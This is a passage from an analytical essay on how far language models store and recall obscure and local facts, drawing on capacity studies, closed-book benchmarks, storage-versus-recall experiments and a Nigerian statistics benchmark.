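A model might fail on obscure facts because it has run out of room to store them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits a model can store (this Li is Yuanzhi Li, a different researcher). They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with the same six attributes that Zucchet and colleagues later used, and trained models only on these biographies. They chose every attribute at random, so they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained.

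A birth date, for example, was one of 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possibilities, which took about 16 bits to store. The birthplace, university, degree subject and employer took between 6.6 and 8.2 bits each. The city where a person worked added no bits because it was determined by the employer. Together, these facts took about 47 bits per person. The researchers used a trained model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits that its weights must hold.

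After seeing each fact stated 1,000 times in training, the models held about 2 bits of information per parameter. This figure barely changed with the model's size or shape. The models could also use the facts to answer questions, so they had not merely memorised sentences.

At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 2 × 10¹² bits. Ten facts of 20 bits each about each of the world's eight billion people would take

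8 × 10⁹ × 10 × 20 = 1.6 × 10¹² bits.

Twenty bits are enough to pick out one possibility in a million, such as a street in a large country. The remaining 0.4 × 10¹² bits, or 50 per person, would have to cover people's names, the language and everything else the model stores. The facts would therefore barely fit, and only under ideal conditions. Allen-Zhu and Li found much lower capacity under other conditions. The last column of this table applies their results to a trillion parameters, far more than in the models they trained.

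| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Share of the 1.6 × 10¹² bits that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | 2 | all |
| 1,000 exposures, mixture of 32 experts | about 1.5 | 96% |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 exposures, weights then compressed to 4 bits each | 0.7 | 44% |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths of the text useless | about 0.05 | 3% |

The bottom row is closest to ordinary web text, where most pages have nothing to do with the fact in question. The loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 when each useful passage began with a marker, much as a web address can identify a reliable site. With 1,000 exposures, the loss from useless text was only a factor of 1.3 even without the marker.

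Giving a model enough exposure to these facts is much harder than giving it enough capacity to store them. Stating each of the 80 billion facts 1,000 times, in ten words each, would take 800 trillion words, about 180,000 times the length of the English Wikipedia. For most people, nobody has published ten such facts even once. A developer could generate the repetitions automatically, but someone would first have to collect the facts, and a database would then store them more cheaply and accurately than a model.

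Exposure also seems to explain many of the failures in Bojie Li's tests. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a 7-billion-parameter model could store if it trained on them long enough. Many of Bojie Li's harder questions concern institutions and places with Wikipedia pages, yet models with hundreds of billions of parameters get them wrong. These models have enough capacity for the facts, but the facts appeared too rarely in their training data, among too much other text. Larger models probably do better because they can learn a fact from fewer exposures, though his tests cannot separate this from the effect of extra capacity.

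Step 3 of the sceptical argument, that models have poor knowledge of what people seldom write about, is therefore true of present models but need not remain true. If a developer obtained detailed records of a district and trained a large model on them repeatedly, the model could learn them. Whether such records exist and who can obtain them would then matter more than the model's size.

### Closed-book scores in late 2026

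Two other benchmarks measure what leading models can state from memory. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a corrected set of 1,000 short factual questions that Google built from an earlier OpenAI benchmark. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy rose from 54.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The questions cover politics, science, art, sport and similar subjects, and their makers selected them because GPT-4 and, in part, later models did poorly on them. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models, but they do not measure the share of obscure facts a model can recall.

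A model's tendency to decline questions also distorts these scores. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that, without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 per cent of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 per cent. In August 2026 the research group began telling models that wrong answers carried no penalty and asking for their best guess. The average share of declined questions fell from 15 per cent to under 1 per cent, and the group retired its older scores.

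The second benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis and tests more specialised knowledge. Its 6,000 questions come from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Besides accuracy, the paper reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not lower the score.

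At the launch in November 2025, even the leading models had net scores only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). The highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis listed in April 2026 was 57 per cent, for GPT-5.5. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported accuracies of 65.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 67.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1. However, Fable 5.1 guessed in 72.6 per cent of the cases where it did not have the right answer, compared with 63.6 per cent for Fable 5, and the two models' net scores were level.

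In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its benchmark and named the new version *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on it, 68 per cent, but a net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong) of 46, so it answers about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Its published error rate implies that it answers about 59 per cent correctly and 5 per cent wrongly.

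When Fable 5 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted a strong relationship between accuracy and size among open-weight models on this benchmark too. Most leading developers do not disclose their model sizes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the past year's gain came from larger models, better training text or more frequent guessing.

### The 2022 extrapolation

Kandpal and colleagues were right that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of model size. Li found the same relationship in models from many developers instead of one, at sizes up to nearly ten times the largest that Kandpal's team tested. But the team's estimates of the size required, 10¹⁵ parameters or more, now look far too high.

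Tier 6 of Li's benchmark shows how such an estimate can fail. Among open-weight models, accuracy on this tier rises by 7.7 points per tenfold increase in size, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 16.5 per cent. At that rate, a model would have to be about 4 million times as large (10^(50.9/7.7)), with more than 6 × 10¹⁸ parameters, to match GPT-5.5's 67.4 per cent. OpenAI does not disclose the size of GPT-5.5, but it must be far smaller than this, because that many parameters would fill six million terabytes even at one byte each.

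The slope is misleading because accuracy on questions of a given obscurity follows an S-shaped curve as model size increases. It stays low at first, then rises steeply, and levels off near the top. A straight line fits the low part well but greatly overestimates the size needed for a high score. BLOOM's results on rare questions may have come from the low part. BLOOM also dates from a time when the largest models were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, so more training text could have raised its accuracy without any increase in size.

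The comparison is indirect because Li used different questions. His results don't support a confident new forecast either. If the trend in overall scores continued, a model about 12 times the size of GPT-5.5 would answer every question correctly, but if the tier 7 trend continued, even a millionfold increase in size would raise the tier 7 score by only about 13 points.

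## Facts that models store but cannot recall

Larger models correctly answer more questions about obscure facts, but closed-book scores cannot show whether they store more facts or recall them better. In February 2026, Calderon and colleagues tested storage and recall separately in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest models had stored nearly all of these facts, including most of those from rarely viewed pages, but often failed to recall them. The researchers concluded that errors on long-tail facts are now mainly failures of recall. Their evidence is good for facts in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages but much weaker for more obscure facts.

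### How the experiment separates storage from recall

Calderon and colleagues sampled 10,000 Wikipedia pages and had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out facts from the opening paragraphs and write ten questions about each fact. Two questions test encoding by supplying the page's text up to the missing fact, and a model needs to pass only one. Four test knowledge without the text, and the model must pass all four. Two of these are direct questions, such as where Oasis first played, and two are reverse questions, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk club. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions. Each model answered every question eight times.

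The researchers asked the knowledge questions with and without thinking, which is intermediate text that the model writes before it answers. They tested encoding only with thinking turned off, so that a model could not work out the answer from other facts. Facts fall into five profiles based on these results, and the percentages for three models are shown here.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
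|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes, without thinking | 36.2 | 61.6 | 72.2 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 8.6 | 21.5 | 14.9 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 31.6 | 12.2 | 10.9 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | 23.1 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

GPT-5 had encoded 95 per cent of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98 per cent. But when run without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 34 per cent of all the facts despite having encoded them. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figure was 26 per cent.

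In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter model. Recall failures rose from 13 to 32 per cent because the larger model stored more facts, including some it could not recall.

### Popular and rare pages

To compare popular facts with rare ones, Calderon and colleagues took the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of their pages. These are GPT-5's results:

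| Percentage, GPT-5 | Most-viewed fifth | Least-viewed fifth | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 98.4 | 90.7 | 7.6 |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 77.8 | 52.9 | 24.9 |
| Encoded facts recalled directly or with thinking | 93.8 | 79.3 | 14.5 |

The recall figures cover only facts that GPT-5 had encoded. Of all the facts from rare pages, it encoded and directly recalled 48 per cent (0.907 × 0.529), compared with 77 per cent for popular pages. Better recall would raise the figure for rare pages far more than better encoding would. The figure would have been 71 per cent if GPT-5 had recalled rare facts as reliably as popular ones, but only 52 per cent if it had encoded them as often as popular ones.

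Smaller models encode fewer of the facts from rare pages than from popular ones. Gemma 3 27B encoded 88.1 per cent of the facts from popular pages and 65.4 per cent of those from rare ones, a gap almost as large as its gap in recall.

### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but not recalled directly. It recovered only 5 to 15 per cent of the facts they had not encoded, or 5 to 20 per cent according to another part of the paper. The researchers infer that thinking mostly helps a model recall facts it has encoded, since the one-step questions leave little to deduce.

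*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with Calderon's paper, examined how reasoning helps models recall facts, mainly in Gemini 2.5 Flash. It found that part of the benefit comes simply from more computation. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent. Filler never fully matched real reasoning, and beyond about 2,000 tokens, adding more made the results worse.

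The rest of the benefit comes from recalling related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered wrongly without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. It also answered correctly with reasoning turned off when the researchers gave it the facts from that reasoning, minus the answer.

This method can also lead a model to a wrong answer, because some of the facts it recalls along the way are false. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4 per cent of attempts were correct when all the intermediate facts were true, compared with 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On a second set of questions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. The pattern persisted among attempts at the same question, so question difficulty does not fully explain it.

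Recalling related facts probably helps least with the most obscure subjects. A model that has stored the names of the first nine kings of Nepal can use them to recall the tenth, but it may not have stored a similar list of a small town's mayors.

Training models to recall better has so far brought modest gains. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that telling a reasoning model to think step by step added about one percentage point on factual questions, and that further training could improve recall. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write down connecting facts before answering. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of widely varying popularity, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 18.0 to 21.2 per cent. An 8-billion-parameter model that could already reason improved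 only from 22.3 to 22.5 per cent.

### Whether the long tail is now a recall problem

Calderon and colleagues argue in their paper that errors on rare facts reflect failures of recall "rather than 'missing knowledge'". In their August 2026 summary for Google Research, they claim more cautiously that many rare facts are not absent from the model. The more cautious claim fits the evidence better.

The facts are not very rare. Each comes from the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia page, and the researchers chose facts that models were likely to have encoded. They discarded any fact if a Google search suggested that it had several answers or needed clarification. Developers often include Wikipedia in their training text more than once, so a model may have seen a page many times even if few people read it. The researchers call page views an imperfect measure of rarity and expect a better one to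 strengthen their findings. A better measure might also reveal more encoding failures.

The encoding test also gives the model a lot of help. One fact it tests is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The text given to the model names the band, its city, the year it formed and the other three founders, and stops just before Paterson's name. Someone asking about an obscure band would rarely know all this.

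This much context might let a model guess some answers it had never stored. The researchers tried to exclude guessable facts, and the smallest Gemma model passed the encoding test on only 14 per cent of the facts tested, so the context alone does not reveal most answers. A stronger model might still infer more of them. Testing models on pages written after their training would show how often they can infer answers they have not stored.

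Part of the gap between encoding and recall also comes from the scoring. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would pass at least one of the two encoding questions for 99 per cent of facts (1 − 0.1²), but all four knowledge questions for only 66 per cent (0.9⁴). The real effect is smaller, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others. Even so, of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions on 83 per cent and all four questions on about 65 per cent. Someone who asked only direct questions, such as where Oasis first played, would therefore see about half the headline failure rate.

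Reverse questions still matter for local knowledge because a model might correctly state a named official's job but fail to name the official who holds it. GPT-5 passed both reverse questions on 74 per cent of encoded facts, and on 91 per cent when it could choose from four options. The improvement suggests that it had often stored the connection, although choosing from a list also makes guessing easier.

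GPT-5 had not encoded 1.6 per cent of the facts from popular pages and 9.3 per cent of those from rare pages, a nearly sixfold increase. Its rate of failure to recall encoded facts directly about doubled, from 22.2 to 47.1 per cent. Encoding failures were less common than recall failures on both sets of pages, but they rose proportionally faster as pages became less popular. They could become the more common failure for subjects more obscure than any in the benchmark.

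The distinction between facts a model lacks and facts it stores but cannot recall may also be too simple. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that a model can rely on different parameters for the same fact in different tasks. A model that can complete a Wikipedia sentence may therefore lack a version of the fact that it can use to answer a question. Better prompts might then not be enough, and the model might need more training on questions.

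### Why other tests find so much missing

Two other large tests found that models miss most obscure facts. The first, *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), covers local culture in far more detail than Calderon's benchmark. It asked five open-weight models, with between 8 and 120 billion parameters, about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. Each model was asked about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. A fact counted as known if at least 75 per cent of the answers were right, and as unknown if fewer than 25 per cent were.

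Depending on the model and language, 67 to 93 per cent of the facts were unknown. Even among the most popular tenth, at least 58 per cent were unknown. The automatic grader was sometimes too strict, so the true shares are somewhat lower. Thinking raised the share of known facts only a little. For Gemma 4 12B, it rose from 6.5 to 9.0 per cent in Arabic and from 10.0 to 11.7 per cent in English.

Aijaz and colleagues conclude that the unknown facts are missing from the models, because for 91 to 98 per cent of them, none of eight attempts produced the right answer. Repeated failure does not establish this, since a model would also fail repeatedly on a fact it had stored but could not recall. The researchers did not test whether the models could complete the facts in context. A simple classifier could usually separate known from unknown facts using a model's internal activity, but this does not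 show whether an unknown fact is missing or unreachable. The researchers accept that some facts might be stored but unrecoverable, and say that the difference has no practical importance.

The two studies found similar rates of recall, although they reached different conclusions. Gemma 3 27B had encoded 65.4 per cent of Calderon's rare facts and directly recalled 32.5 per cent of those, or 21 per cent of all the rare facts. The slightly larger Gemma 4 31B correctly stated 17 per cent of the Arabic Wikipedia facts when asked in English. The facts and the scoring differ, so the similarity may be partly luck, but both results show that models of this size can state only about a fifth of such facts when asked. The studies differ on how much of the rest is stored, and only Calderon's tested that.

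In the second test, Li's benchmark, even the best models answered only about a quarter of the questions in the hardest tier, whereas GPT-5 had encoded over 90 per cent of Calderon's rare facts. The results differ mainly because of how the researchers chose their questions. Calderon's team looked for facts that models had probably stored, while Li reserved the hardest tier for questions that his reference models had got wrong. Half of the questions in that tier are about computer scientists, many of whom probably have no Wikipedia page. Most of the others ask for details such as the year an institution was founded, whereas only about 5 per cent of the answers in Calderon's benchmark are dates.

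Models do not seem to have stored most of the hardest facts in Li's tests. Thinking helped most on questions of medium difficulty and not at all on the hardest. If models had stored many of the hardest facts but could not recall them, thinking should have recovered some, as it did in Calderon's experiment. This evidence is indirect, because thinking also made some models decline more questions. Li could test for storage directly by giving models the opening of the relevant Wikipedia page, where one exists, and checking whether they could then complete the fact.

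Models can store facts about subjects that have no Wikipedia page. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes about a million encyclopedia articles that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory. In a random sample of 1,000, 433 were about subjects with no Wikipedia page. The web had usable evidence on 311 of these subjects. It confirmed 57.6 per cent of the model's claims and contradicted 0.6 per cent, and the other 41.8 per cent could not be verified. The model came up with the subjects itself, so these results do not show what share of the facts outside Wikipedia it has stored.

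Calderon's results weaken step 3 of the sceptical argument, the claim that models know little about what people seldom write about. Some apparent ignorance is a failure to recall stored facts, which thinking or a few related facts can often fix. But this applies to facts in an encyclopedia. None of these tests shows that models have stored the kind of local detail that appears once on a council website or isn't written down at all.

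### Knowing one side of a disagreement

Each question in Calderon's benchmark has one accepted answer, but local facts are often disputed. Suppose two families claim the same field and the local newspaper has mostly reported one family's claim. A model that names that family as the owner would pass an ordinary factual test, but someone relying on the answer would not learn of the other family or have any reason to look for it. An answer of "I don't know" would at least have prompted them to check.

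In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of failure with a benchmark called ElephantBench. They searched web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training text, and looked for pairs that disagreed about the same fact. They kept a disagreement only if independent, authoritative sources supported both accounts. They turned about 400 disagreements into 1,094 closed-book questions, and instructed models to give every value they recalled if reputable sources differed.

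The best of 32 models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, gave both accounts on 52.4 per cent of the questions. It gave only one on 45.3 per cent and failed on 2.4 per cent. GPT-5.5 had almost the same results. Both models nearly always gave at least one account, so they would have scored almost full marks on a test that accepted either.

Pan and colleagues counted the pages in a public web collection that supported each account. When more pages supported the more common account, models failed less often but usually gave only that account. They gave both accounts more often when more pages supported the less common one. The collection is not the models' training text, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that adding more text about a place will not necessarily teach a model what a minority there says.

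Reasoning raised the share of complete answers by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly lowered it for two very small models. Without reasoning, one of the small models answered that Frederick Douglass was born in 1818 and that some sources give 1817, but with reasoning it answered that records consistently confirm 1818.

Many of the questions are about famous people, and some of the second accounts hardly conflict with the first. For Mother Teresa's birth date, the expected answer includes both 26 and 27 August 1910, although 27 August was the date of her baptism. A model might also omit an account it can recall because the source seems unreliable. The benchmark does not test whether models had stored the accounts they omitted.

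Of the topics tested, public affairs is the closest to local knowledge. Averaged across the models, 38.7 per cent of answers about people, organisations and events were complete, but only 12.0 per cent of those about government and civic affairs were. One question asked how many members of New Zealand's parliament voted for a marriage bill at its first reading. News reports gave both 80 and 78, but none of the 32 models mentioned both figures.

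## The same questions asked about Nigeria, Britain and the United States

People write far more about some countries than about others, so models should answer questions about the neglected ones less accurately. Language complicates any test of this, because a Nigerian may ask about Nigeria in Yorùbá or Hausa, which are also rare in training text. A wrong answer could then come from a gap in the model's knowledge of the country or from trouble with the language of the question. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures these separately, as a "knowledge effect" and a "language effect".

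### One hundred questions in fifteen versions

Native speakers and statisticians at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the average number of children per woman. They wrote them in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, then translated them into English. The team also asked each question about the United Kingdom and the United States, with a local equivalent where changing the country's name would have sounded odd. The answers came from official statistics.

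Each of the eight models therefore received 1,500 questions, in five languages and about three countries. The models had no search tools and were told to give only the answer. Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested, graded the answers. It accepted rounded or very close figures, such as 89 for 88.9 per cent, and marked materially different ones wrong.

If the language stays the same and the country changes, a fall in accuracy points to a knowledge effect. If the country stays the same and the language changes, the fact is identical, so a fall points to a language effect. These are the averages for all eight models:

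| Percentage correct, by country asked about | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| UK | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| US | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |

In English, the models scored about 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on the same questions about Britain and the United States. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered their scores on the Nigerian questions by only 9 points. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that gaps in the models' knowledge affect scores more than the language of the questions does.

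The country mattered more than the language, but by less than the 30-point gap between countries and the 9-point gap between languages suggest. The models scored only 20 points on the Nigerian questions in English, so switching to Yorùbá could not lower the score by more than that. On the UK and US questions, scores were 22 to 24 points lower in Yorùbá. As a share of the English score, the loss was 44 per cent for Nigeria and the UK, and 47 per cent for the US. Asking about Nigeria instead of the UK cut the score by 59 per cent in both languages.

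The language effect also varies between models. On the UK and US questions, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 did nearly as well in the Nigerian languages as in English, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost about two thirds of their score. Accuracy mostly rose with the amount of text in each language, as measured by Wikipedia articles. Pidgin, with only about 1,600 articles, was the exception. It derives from English, so a model that reads English can follow much of it.

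### Letting the models answer in English

Afolabi and colleagues tested whether models know facts about Nigeria but can't express them in languages such as Yorùbá. They kept the questions in the Nigerian languages but asked for answers in English. Average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +1.9 points, depending on the language, so expressing the answer was not the obstacle.

They also go too far in inferring that a model that fails on a question in Yorùbá does not know the fact. When the models answered in English, accuracy on Yorùbá questions rose from 11.2 to about 13 per cent, 7 points below the score when the question was also in English. The models could therefore state some of these figures when asked in English but not when asked in Yorùbá, perhaps because they misread the Yorùbá question.

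This experiment also can't distinguish a fact the model never stored from one it stored but fails to recall. A storage test like the one Calderon's team used would involve giving a model the passage of the survey report that leads up to the figure. Without such a test, the knowledge effect shows only that models don't produce the Nigerian figure. Their weights may still hold it.

### What else could widen the gap

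The Nigerian questions draw on very few sources, and one survey report published in 2025 supplied 81 of the 100 answers. Some of the models may have finished training before it appeared, or soon afterwards, when few other pages had repeated its figures. Afolabi and colleagues reply that the models did no better on the 2006 census, with 9.2 per cent correct against 8.6 per cent for the recent survey. But only three questions concern that census, and one of them asks how many population classifications it used, so this comparison is too limited to rule out the survey's date as part of the explanation for the low scores.

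Some of the British and American answers may also be easier to guess. Eight of the UK answers and nine of the US ones come from an international programme that monitors water supply and sanitation. In rich countries most such figures are close to 100 per cent, so a model could get them right without having learned them. This could explain several points of the 30-point gap, though hardly all of it.

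The researchers compared the US with the UK to check whether a country's prominence online explains the results. There is far more about the US online, but the two countries' scores never differed by more than about a point, so the researchers concluded that prominence could not be the cause of Nigeria's deficit. This is a weak control because, on the curve that Kandpal's team measured for BLOOM, tripling the number of documents would raise accuracy by only about 5 points, which a set of 100 questions could easily miss. The shortage of text about Nigerian statistics may be far greater than threefold. A country's overall prominence is also a poor guide to how often people repeat a particular figure, since British newspapers report the birth rate every year regardless of the country's share of the web.

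No group of people took the test for comparison, and few people, even among the officials who use such figures, would know them by heart. A low score therefore shows that the models recall the figures poorly, but not that they do worse than a well-informed Nigerian would without looking anything up.

### Whether stronger models do better

The paper's abstract states that "scale does not help", on the ground that no model exceeded 31 per cent on Nigerian statistics. Its own results give a less simple picture:

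| Model | Parameters | Nigerian questions in English, % | In Yorùbá, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | undisclosed | 29 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | undisclosed | 28 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | undisclosed | 28 | 24 |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 18 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 17 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 15 | 5 |
| N-ATLaS | 8 billion | 15 | 8 |
| AfroLlama-V1 | 8 billion | 11 | 5 |

In English, the three strongest models scored nearly twice as high as the other five. The developers of those three don't disclose their models' sizes, so it is unclear how much of this difference is due to size. Among the models of known size, accuracy hardly rose between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, which favours the paper's claim. However, these models come from different developers, and the two smallest had extra training in African languages. Elsewhere, Afolabi and colleagues write that closing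 the gap seems to need either frontier scale or more African facts in training, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract.

Stronger models also scored higher on the UK and US questions. The best three scored between 66 and 79 per cent, and the published averages imply that the other five scored between 32 and 40 per cent. The best three scored roughly twice as high as the other five for all three countries, so the gap between Nigeria and the other two countries grew from about 20 percentage points to about 45.

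Extra training in a language did little to improve factual accuracy. N-ATLaS, which Nigerian developers built on one of Meta's Llama models, was trained on about 200,000 examples in each of Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. It answered 12 per cent of the questions about Nigeria correctly in Hausa and 6 per cent in Igbo. The developer's nationality made no visible difference either. Two of the three American models scored higher on the US than on the UK, by 1 point and 7 points, and the third scored 8 points lower.

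### Fifty-four African countries

To find out whether Nigeria was a special case, Afolabi and colleagues built a set of 118 to 125 English questions for each African country and tested Claude Opus 5 on them. The sets cover statistics and include some questions on politics and culture.

| Subject | Questions | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 642 | 97.7 |
| Culture | 689 | 95.8 |
| Statistics | 5,358 | 26.0 |

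Nigeria's overall score of 36.0 per cent was not unusual for Africa, where the average was 40.1 and countries ranged from 28.8 for Chad to 58.4 for Morocco. The ranking did not simply follow wealth. Seychelles, which the World Bank classes as a high-income country, scored 29.4 per cent, against 52.8 for Guinea and 54.0 for Uganda. Seychelles has only about 100,000 people, and most of the text about it is probably about tourism.

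The original Nigerian questions showed a similar split. On eleven questions about the statistical system itself, such as what the abbreviation NPC stands for (the National Population Commission), the eight models averaged 59.8 per cent across the five languages. These questions accounted for over 40 per cent of all the correct answers about Nigeria. Models seem to find numbers hard in general. In tests on US counties, other researchers found that models did far worse on numerical questions than on narrative ones. Afolabi and colleagues argue that the difficulty of numbers cannot be the whole explanation, because the same models did much better on British and American numbers.

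The earlier disagreement between studies of Africa may have the same cause. Afri-MCQA, a benchmark on everyday African culture, found that language was the larger obstacle. Models know much of the culture, so an unfamiliar language can keep them from answering many questions they could otherwise answer. They know few of the statistics in any language, so the language of the question makes less difference.

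### Which kind of knowledge the sceptics need

The low score for statistics is weaker support than it first appears for step 3 of the sceptical argument, that models know poorly what people seldom write about. Hayek argued that local knowledge cannot reach the centre as statistics, whereas fertility rates and census totals are the kind of knowledge that a central planner does have. A system that cannot recall them can look them up in government records.

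The sceptics' claim is about people and arrangements, and the closest category here is politics. Claude Opus 5's score of 97.7 per cent in that category doesn't refute the claim either. Each country had only about 12 politics questions, on matters such as capitals and national leaders, which are the most written-about political facts a country has. Someone trying to gain influence in a Nigerian state would also want to know things the benchmark doesn't test, such as who decides on land permits, which local chairmen answer to the governor and which traders finance those chairmen.

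Information about what the public believes may be closer to what a political actor needs. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that models could predict these perceptions in countries around the world, with larger errors in poorer countries and in those where fewer people use the internet. The relationship was moderate, with income per head explaining 11 to 27 per cent of the variation in error between countries, depending on the model, and internet use explaining 8 to 24 per cent. This suggests that models contain less knowledge of public opinion in poorer countries, but still a substantial amount.

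### Why public figures leave so little trace

The Nigerian figures are all public, but Afolabi and colleagues suggest that models learn them poorly because they appear in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose. Models learn by predicting the next token, so a sentence that begins "Nigeria's fertility rate in 2024 was" trains them to link that description to the figure. In a table, the same figure may follow a string of other numbers, far from its heading, and software that extracts text from PDFs can also scramble the rows and columns.

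The researchers did not test this hypothesis, and some of their results count against a narrow version of it. Claude Opus 5 got 74 per cent of the statistics for the 54 countries wrong, even though they came from databases of the World Bank and an international survey programme, which anyone can query without opening a PDF. British and American agencies also publish tables, and a single report from the US National Center for Health Statistics supplied 26 of the American answers. A simpler explanation is that journalists, students and officials keep repeating British and American figures in ordinary sentences, but seldom do this for Nigerian ones. If so, the format would matter mainly when nobody has restated the figure elsewhere.

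To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could train one model on the tables as they stand and another on the same figures written out as sentences, with equal repetition. If tables are the problem, the second model should do much better. Afolabi and colleagues propose adding statistical tables to training as future work, but they are inconsistent about the remedy. In their analysis, they prefer letting models look up figures to training them further, while in their conclusion they call for more African data in the training text.

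Language models can also make mistakes when looking up a figure in a table. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026) describes a test in which researchers at the International Monetary Fund asked ChatGPT for the growth rates of the G7 countries from the Fund's latest *World Economic Outlook*. When they repeated the request ten times in one conversation, 34 per cent of the responses were correct. The share was 17 per cent in ten separate conversations and 14 per cent in five attempts with the report loaded. There were too few attempts for the differences between these figures to mean much, but the model was usually wrong, even about the world's largest rich economies and even with the report loaded.

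*StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution in which the model only turns the user's question into a query to an official database, which then returns the published number. This requires the statistical agency to offer such a database and label its data clearly. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) likewise warns that the reliability of an AI answer depends on how its source is structured. A national office that publishes only scanned reports would gain least from this approach.

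### Earlier comparisons between countries

The gap between rich and poor countries was visible in much older models. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023 about 11 World Bank statistics, including population, unemployment and carbon emissions, for about 200 countries. They measured how far each answer a was from the true value b:

error = |a − b| / max(a, b).

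If a country has 10 million people, answers of 5 million and 20 million both have an error of 0.5, and a perfect answer has an error of 0. This measure gives partial credit, unlike the Nigerian test, which marks answers as right or wrong.

The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa. It rose steadily as income fell, from 0.346 in high-income countries to 0.480 in low-income ones. Guessing may also have contributed to this gap, since nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity and a model can answer 100 per cent without knowing anything about the country. Neither a country's population nor the total size of its economy was strongly related to the error.

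The models sometimes cited the World Bank as their source. The average error in 650 such answers was 0.465, so the citation didn't mean the figure was right, though it did point to where the right figure could be found. One model, from Cohere, had a version that could search the web. Searching cut its average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and the gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02. This was one model from a generation now long out of date, but the result fits poorly with step 4 of the sceptical argument, because the knowledge these models lacked about poor countries could mostly be found by searching the web.

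Newer tests of other kinds of fact give a similar ranking, with some exceptions. *TiEBe* (2025), which asks more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions, found that accuracy tended to be higher for countries with higher income and human development. Accuracy fell sharply in Amharic and in Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea. In *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts, models of all families and sizes did worst on Africa and Asia but did as well on South America as on Europe and North America. Most of these regional differences don't show in the overall score, because 78 per cent of the material is North American.

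*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer exception. It tested eight older models on the wars, leaders, monuments and national parks of nine countries. The models did best in English and other Western languages, yet some answered more accurately about India, China and Japan than about Germany or Spain. All nine countries are large and well documented, so this doesn't contradict the Nigerian result. But it shows that whether a country is Western is a poor proxy for how much people have written about it.

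### School exams and professional licences

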